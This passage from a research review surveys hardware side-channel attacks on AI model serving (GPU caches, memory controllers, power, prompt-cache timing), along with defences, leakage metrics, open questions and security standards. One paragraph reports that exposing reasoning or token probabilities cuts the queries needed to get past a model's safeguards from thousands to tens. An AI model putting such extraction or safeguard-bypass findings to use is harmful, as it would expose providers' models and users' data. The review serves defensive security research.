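| Whole server for one customer | Attacks by other customers on the same server | Paying for unused hardware | Provider, or a customer who rents the server | No, but no neighbour is left to attack |
| Cache partitioning | Attacks through the divided cache | Less cache for each tenant | Chip maker or provider | Researchers got around MIG through other shared parts |
| Separate memory controllers | Delays in main memory | Fewer places to put customers; slowdown unmeasured | Provider | No |
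| Footprint flattening | Differences in how much main memory a victim touches | 256 mebibytes of constantly used memory; slowdown unmeasured | Customer or developer of the serving software | Yes; no better than guessing |
| Constant-time code | Instructions and addresses that depend on a secret | Extra computation and programming work | Software developer | No, but exact constancy leaves nothing to learn |
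| Masking | Power and electromagnetic measurements | Quadratic growth in overhead | Chip designer or software developer | Can offer a mathematical proof |
| Decoy networks | Cache attacks on a model's architecture | 33% to 47% more running time | Customer | No |
| Blocking performance counters | Attacks that read the counters | Harder performance tuning | GPU maker or provider | Yes; timing alone scored over 83% in *NVBleed* |
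| CloakLM | Rebuilding a model from raw memory or PCIe traffic | 1.5 seconds per shuffle and slower loading | Customer who runs the model | No |
| Leak detection with Owl | Leaks in GPU code that depend on the input | Hours of testing per function | Software developer | Does not apply |

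## What does research still need to establish?

Researchers have shown in the laboratory that hardware signals can expose a network's design, and sometimes its weights or text. They know much less about how much a large commercial service leaks, or how much an attacker would gain from the leak.

### What researchers put on the agenda

In 2020, Hong and colleagues asked in very general terms for more work on how hardware side channels affect the security of deep learning. Lee and colleagues named two specific topics in 2025. The first is how language models affect hardware security, since attackers could use them to write malicious circuits and chip designers could use them to look for flaws. The second is whether defences can protect much larger models without slowing them down too much.

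In their survey, Mohammadi and colleagues call for more research on transformers and on training across many devices, on attacks and defences that combine hardware and software, and on watermarks. A watermark is a hidden mark that lets a model's owner recognise a stolen copy.

The survey's own reference list includes two cache attacks on language models and a study of transformers that used a GPU's power draw and temperature, so its description of transformers as "largely unexplored" was already doubtful when it was published. Since then, *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) has described an attack that extracts prompts and answers from physical emissions. The attack works because the model computes each generated token separately, and each computation leaves its own trace. *SparSEEty* (2026) presents a way to extract tokens from serving systems that exploit sparsity by skipping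 parts of the model that a particular token does not need.

| Topic | Progress | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Attacks recover prompts, answers and the names of models | Tests on frontier-sized models |
| Training across many devices | The *NVBleed* team identified networks training on up to eight GPUs | Training across many servers, or across devices that keep their own data |
| Combined hardware and software attacks | GPUBreach joined memory bit flips to a weakness in a driver | Defences that cover both |
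| Watermarks | A 2021 proposal uses cache leakage to detect copied designs | Tests of whether side channels help a thief remove a watermark |
| Language models as tools | Attackers use them to fill gaps in recovered text | Evidence on whether they can find leaks in chip designs |
| Defences for large models | CloakLM hides a model's memory layout without slowing each step | Protection against timing and power measurements at the same scale |

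These lists leave out some basic questions. For example, none of them includes measurements on working commercial services, although the 2020 claim was about such services.

### Measurements on production services

No one has published a hardware attack on a frontier-sized model that serves many users in large batches. The largest model that Song and colleagues attacked had 14 billion weights, and they could separate its answers only when requests arrived one at a time. A large batch might hide each customer among the others, but it might also give the attacker a stronger and steadier signal of the service's total activity.

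Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, tested whether customers of three live services could detect one another's work. They sent either a very long new prompt or one of only 64 tokens, chosen at random, with short requests just before and after it. They then checked whether the response times of the short requests revealed which prompt they had sent. The table gives the advantage over guessing, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is certainty.

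| Service | Timing the request itself | Timing a request sent just after it | Upper bound for the later request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.997 | −0.004 | 0.019 |
| OpenAI | 0.793 | −0.010 | 0.037 |
| Gemini | 0.992 | −0.010 | 0.035 |

The long prompt clearly delayed its own response, so the test could detect a delay of that size. The prompt had no detectable effect on the other requests. This is reassuring, because in laboratory tests, requests waiting behind a cache hit finished sooner, which revealed the hit. A large service probably spreads requests over so many machines that two customers seldom wait in the same queue.

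The result covers only the routes and models tested, and none of those models was its company's strongest. It also concerns customers who time responses over the internet, whereas someone running a program on a neighbouring GPU could see signals that never reach a customer's connection.

Sun and Xiao used the finding to design a defence that reduces throughput less than giving each account a separate cache. Their system shares one prompt cache among all customers, but when another customer's text speeds up a request, the system delays the response until it would have been ready without that text. Attackers who timed their own requests had an advantage of at most 0.07, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. The system kept about 98% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing, while separate caches kept about 95%. These results answer part of Lee and colleagues' question about scale, but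 only for services where customers cannot detect one another's load.

For attacks from a neighbouring GPU, the best evidence on production software is still that Song and colleagues failed to detect vLLM with LMCache. They compared steady and bursty traffic but could not establish why, partly because they had only ten measurement windows for each. Another of their tests suggests that bursts help to hide traffic. They kept the victim's average rate at 8 gigabytes per second and varied how much of the time it was writing. The delay grew from 2.2 nanoseconds when it wrote a quarter of the time to 4.5 when it wrote constantly. This result also came from a single run, in which the baseline drifted by tens of nanoseconds.

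The difference matters to providers because, if bursts hide the traffic, a change in the serving software could expose it again even if the amount of data stayed the same. Researchers could test whether they do by running SGLang, which leaked, and vLLM with LMCache on the same server, with both set to write at the same average rate.

Hong and colleagues' 2020 claim needs a larger experiment, which only a provider could allow. Researchers would rent a GPU beside their own copy of a frontier-sized model on the provider's normal servers, choose their attack method in advance and report every run. They would then raise the number of simultaneous requests from one to several hundred. If, at eight requests, the attack did no better than guessing, ordinary traffic would protect most busy services against it. If it still recovered individual answers at 200, the claim would have much stronger support.

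### A common measure of leakage

Researchers usually report how often an attack guesses correctly, which depends heavily on what it has to guess. Mutual information is a more general measure. It is the amount by which an observation *O* reduces uncertainty about a secret *S*:

*I*(*S*; *O*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *O*)

*H*(*S*) is the uncertainty before the observation and *H*(*S* | *O*) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. For a secret that takes each value *s* with probability *p*(*s*), the uncertainty in bits is

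*H*(*S*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*)

Suppose the secret is whether a model refused a request, and refusals and answers are equally common. The uncertainty at the start is one bit. If the attacker's guess is right 90% of the time in both cases, the uncertainty left is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the guess carries about 0.53 bits. An attacker who is right nine times out of ten has therefore learned only about half of the secret.

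An attack accuracy of 90% can mean that the attacker has learned nothing. If a model refuses only one request in ten, someone who always guesses "answered" is right 90% of the time without measuring anything. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how often each outcome occurs.

The number of possible answers matters too. If an attack picks from *N* equally likely options with accuracy *a*, and its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, its guesses carry

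log₂ *N* + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*) / (*N* − 1))

bits. The table applies this to some attacks from earlier sections.

| What the attacker identified | Options | Accuracy | Approximate bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software framework (Zhang and colleagues) | 6 | 100% | 2.6 |
| Language model (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | 20 | 94% | 3.7 |
| Website (Jin and colleagues) | 100 | 91% | 5.6 |

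The attack with the lowest accuracy reveals the most information. But even these numbers can't be used to determine which attack is best, because the researchers chose the candidate models. Twenty models of different sizes are fairly easy to tell apart by timing, but a timing attack might do no better than guessing among twenty customised versions of one model, since they all do the same amount of work in the same order. A real victim may also run a model that is not among the candidates.

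Song and colleagues reported both accuracy and mutual information for their test with five memory footprints. The attack was 42% accurate and obtained 0.86 of a possible 2.32 bits, whereas the same accuracy with evenly spread mistakes would give only about 0.18 bits. The difference arises because the attack confused the three largest footprints with one another, so a wrong guess could still reveal that the footprint was large. In general, 0.86 bits about five equally likely options is compatible with a best possible accuracy from about 37% to 71%. Estimates of mutual information from small samples also tend to be too high, so researchers should publish the uncertainty range as well.

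*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) points out that attackers can often combine several readings. If the readings are independent for a fixed secret, *n* of them reveal at most *n* times as much information about the secret as one does, and never more than the secret contains. Papers that report leakage in bits per reading should therefore also state how many readings an attacker can take before the secret changes.

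Mutual information is an average, so it can hide a rare but serious leak. A channel that reveals one customer's password completely and nothing about a thousand others has a low average. *Mutual Information Minimization for Side-Channel Attack Resistance via Optimal Noise Injection* (2025) describes an alternative called maximal leakage, which is the most that an observation can improve an attacker's chance of guessing a secret over a blind guess. In the refusal example, the chance of a correct guess rises from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, or log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits. The advantage that Sun and Xiao use is simpler for yes-or-no secrets. An accuracy of 90% on a balanced test is an advantage of 0.8.

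ISO/IEC 17825, an international standard since 2016, covers how to test cryptographic devices against attacks that do not open the device. AI hardware appears to have no equivalent. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) adapts one of the standard approaches, which compares measurements taken with fixed inputs to measurements taken with varying ones. The usual version compares averages, so it misses a leak that changes only the spread of the measurements. The paper instead uses the Anderson–Darling test, which compares whole distributions. A test of this kind can show that a neural network leaks information, but not how much an attacker could learn.

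A shared benchmark would show which published attacks are strongest. One team could run the attacks on time slicing, MIG and Grace Hopper, with the same models and serving software even where the GPUs had to differ. The models should include near-identical versions and some that the attacker has never seen. Each result should list how often the attack mistook each model for each of the others, so that readers can calculate all the measures above. Song and colleagues have archived their raw measurements and analysis scripts, which would help other teams make such comparisons.

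### Chips with little public testing

Almost all published attacks on data-centre AI chips target NVIDIA GPUs. There appears to be no published side-channel attack on Google's data-centre TPUs or Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, all of which customers can rent. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that new hardware, such as neuromorphic and photonic chips, reaches the market before anyone understands how it leaks information.

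Researchers have concentrated on chips that they can buy cheaply or program freely:

- **Edge TPUs.** After Kurian and colleagues recovered network designs from Google's small Edge TPU, *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposed a way to add protection to these chips.
- **Shared FPGAs.** *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* describes what its authors call the first full-size colour reconstructions of a neural network's input photographs from power measurements on the same chip. Earlier attacks recovered small grey images of handwritten digits.
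- **Accelerators inside processors.** *GATEBLEED* (2025) exploits power gating, which saves energy by switching off an idle circuit. The circuit needs time to start again, so a delay can reveal whether a program has used it recently.

None of these results shows how a large TPU or Trainium chip would behave. Lee and colleagues give a reason to expect less timing leakage, since specialised AI chips generally follow a fixed schedule without branches and complete operations such as ReLU in a set number of clock cycles. An attacker might learn only how long each layer takes, but layer times helped reconstruct whole architectures in 2020. A fixed schedule may also make power attacks easier, because recordings from different runs line up.

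The largest AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor. Lee and colleagues note that some security designs trust this memory because an attacker cannot easily attach a probe to it there. That reasoning does not cover Rowhammer, which needs only a program, and the GPUThor team did not test the newest types of memory.

An inexpensive first experiment would be to repeat Song and colleagues' main-memory test on a server with TPUs or Trainium chips. They expect their channel to exist wherever devices reach main memory through address tables stored in that memory, but they do not claim that it works on other vendors' chips. If a provider never puts two customers on the same server, there is no risk from other customers on it, and measuring power becomes the more important test. For Rowhammer, researchers would need to test many HBM3 and GDDR7 cards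 with access patterns developed for each memory type, because failing to flip bits with patterns designed for older memory is only weak evidence that the newer memory is safe.

### What an attacker gains from a leak

Papers on side channels often end by warning that the leaked information would help in a later attack, but few test whether it does. Song and colleagues, for example, did not test their suggestion that an attacker could match answer lengths to known prompt templates.

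NIST (2026), the American standards institute, makes the same assumption in a draft outline of security controls for AI. It warns that leaked information about a model can lead to more sophisticated attacks, and quotes its own earlier guidance that "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". But that sentence is about giving a model more specific text so that it reveals more, and is not evidence that knowing a network's layer sizes has the same effect.

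*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) offers a way to measure the benefit, although it does not study hardware. It gives the minimum number of queries an attack needs as

*N* = log₂(1/*ε*) / *I*

where *ε* is the error rate the attacker will accept and *I* the number of bits each query reveals. In experiments on seven language models, exposing the model's reasoning or its token probabilities added about 0.5 bits per query. The median number of queries needed to get past a model's safeguards then fell from thousands to tens. The formula shows how such a small addition can matter so much. With an error rate of 1% and 0.005 bits per query, an attacker needs about 1,300 queries. With 0.505 bits, 13 are enough.

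A stolen architecture would not help in quite this way, because the attacker learns it once rather than with every query. To measure its value, researchers could give two groups the same budget for copying a model through its answers, with one group knowing the true architecture and the other using a good public one. They would then compare how many queries each group needed to reach the same accuracy. The same comparison would work for partial weights, with the second group given random numbers instead of the stolen weights. Researchers should run it on a language model, since the existing evidence on stolen architectures comes mainly from small image classifiers.

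Research still needs to establish how much the length of an answer helps an attacker identify the question. Suppose an attacker has a list of 1,024 equally likely questions and the answer's length provides 3 bits of information. About 128 questions would remain, so the attacker would have seven-eighths fewer to test through the prompt cache. The reduction could be much smaller in practice because real questions are not equally likely and answers to the same question vary in length. Researchers could measure it using recorded conversations from consenting participants.

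Nobody has measured how much a secret model architecture would be worth to a rival, and this gap may matter more than the others to a company deciding what to protect. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that the value of leading models will increasingly come from doing AI research inside the company. They therefore want to protect the research and software behind a model as well as its weights. If they are right about where the value will come from, a secret architecture would be worth more to a rival than the published architectures of today's open models suggest.

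### Who counts a leak as a vulnerability

Companies disagree about when a timing leak is a security flaw. NVIDIA did not treat the leakage on Grace Hopper as one, and Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. Makers of serving software have been quicker to accept responsibility. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) cites a security advisory for a timing side channel in vLLM. After *Whisper Leak* reported that packet sizes and timing revealed conversation topics, OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft, xAI and Meta worked with the researchers on the problem.

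The difference in how software projects and chip makers respond to leaks probably has more to do with how hard a leak is to fix than with how serious it is. A software project can publish an update within days, while a chip maker may have to wait for its next design. A chip maker that calls a leak a vulnerability also invites customers to ask for a repair it cannot provide. It would help if chip makers published a threshold, such as a number of bits leaked between tenants per hour, above which they promise to act. That would require an agreed way to measure leakage.

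Customers also need to know what they share with other customers. Several AI companies now state which accounts share a prompt cache, largely because outsiders checked. No similar disclosure appears to exist for memory controllers, GPU links or power supplies, even though Song and colleagues' best defence depends on knowing which memory controller each tenant uses. Researchers could ask ten GPU clouds in writing what their customers share, then rent pairs of machines and test the answers with a covert channel between their own accounts. The 2024 audit of prompt caches worked in much the same way.

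Official standards cover little of this so far. NIST is preparing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. The January 2026 outline includes controls for dividing systems and isolating processes, but not the catalogue's control on covert-channel analysis. NIST describes the list as incomplete, so it could still add that control. It planned to publish the first full draft by June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. In late October, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still had only a concept paper and the outline.

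A second NIST project, the *Cyber AI Profile*, is unfinished. Its preliminary draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and stopping attacks that use AI. The public comment period on it closed in January 2026. The roadmap in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) lists an initial public draft and the final version as later stages.

The most demanding document is the SL5 standard, a first draft from March 2026 by a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies. It describes how to reach the fifth of RAND's security levels and lists side-channel attacks among the threats. Computers that handle the most sensitive models would have to sit in shielded racks that cut the power of electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, or ten-billionfold. The draft also calls for encrypted links between AI chips and protection against tampering.

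In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies test a sample of chips before accepting them. The tests check that the host cannot read the chip's memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned software. A chip could pass all three and still leak information through timing or power use. The draft is also voluntary and covers isolated networks controlled by a single company, so it offers little to customers who share a cloud server.

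The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also leaves out shared services where one customer might spy on another. It examines where existing standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's, fall short for AI data centres, but only for centres that one owner uses to train frontier models. That is a sensible place to start if the main worry is theft by a foreign state.

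### Whether to fix software first

There is a good case for devoting scarce effort to ordinary security. IFP, an American policy institute, attributes a major portion of data intrusions to software vulnerabilities and notes that leading AI laboratories can have billions of lines of code to protect. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists side channels among many ways to attack a laboratory, alongside wrong settings and forgotten copies of sensitive data. Lee and colleagues add that an attacker who takes control of the host processor may be able to read the data it sends to an AI chip without needing a sophisticated attack on the chip. Nanos and colleagues found flaws in commercial GPU clouds that show such simple routes exist.

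The main reply is that a company that waits until it has fixed its software may find that the chips it can buy for the next several years are already designed. Thiergart and colleagues say that hardware security features take years to develop and that AI companies must approach chip makers while a design is still at an early stage. Their task force wants laboratories to be able to reach the fifth security level by 2028 or 2029, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that governments fund work on hardening AI chips against side channels, and calls this work neglected but critical.

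The two arguments mostly concern different people's work. A cloud operator with outdated software should update it before worrying about memory controllers, and doing so uses none of a chip designer's or university laboratory's resources. But the need to decide early is not evidence for any particular protection. Shielding, separate memory paths and constant power draw all add expense or reduce speed, and designers have almost no measurements from production services to help them choose. Those measurements would take months rather than years, so they should come before any expensive redesign.
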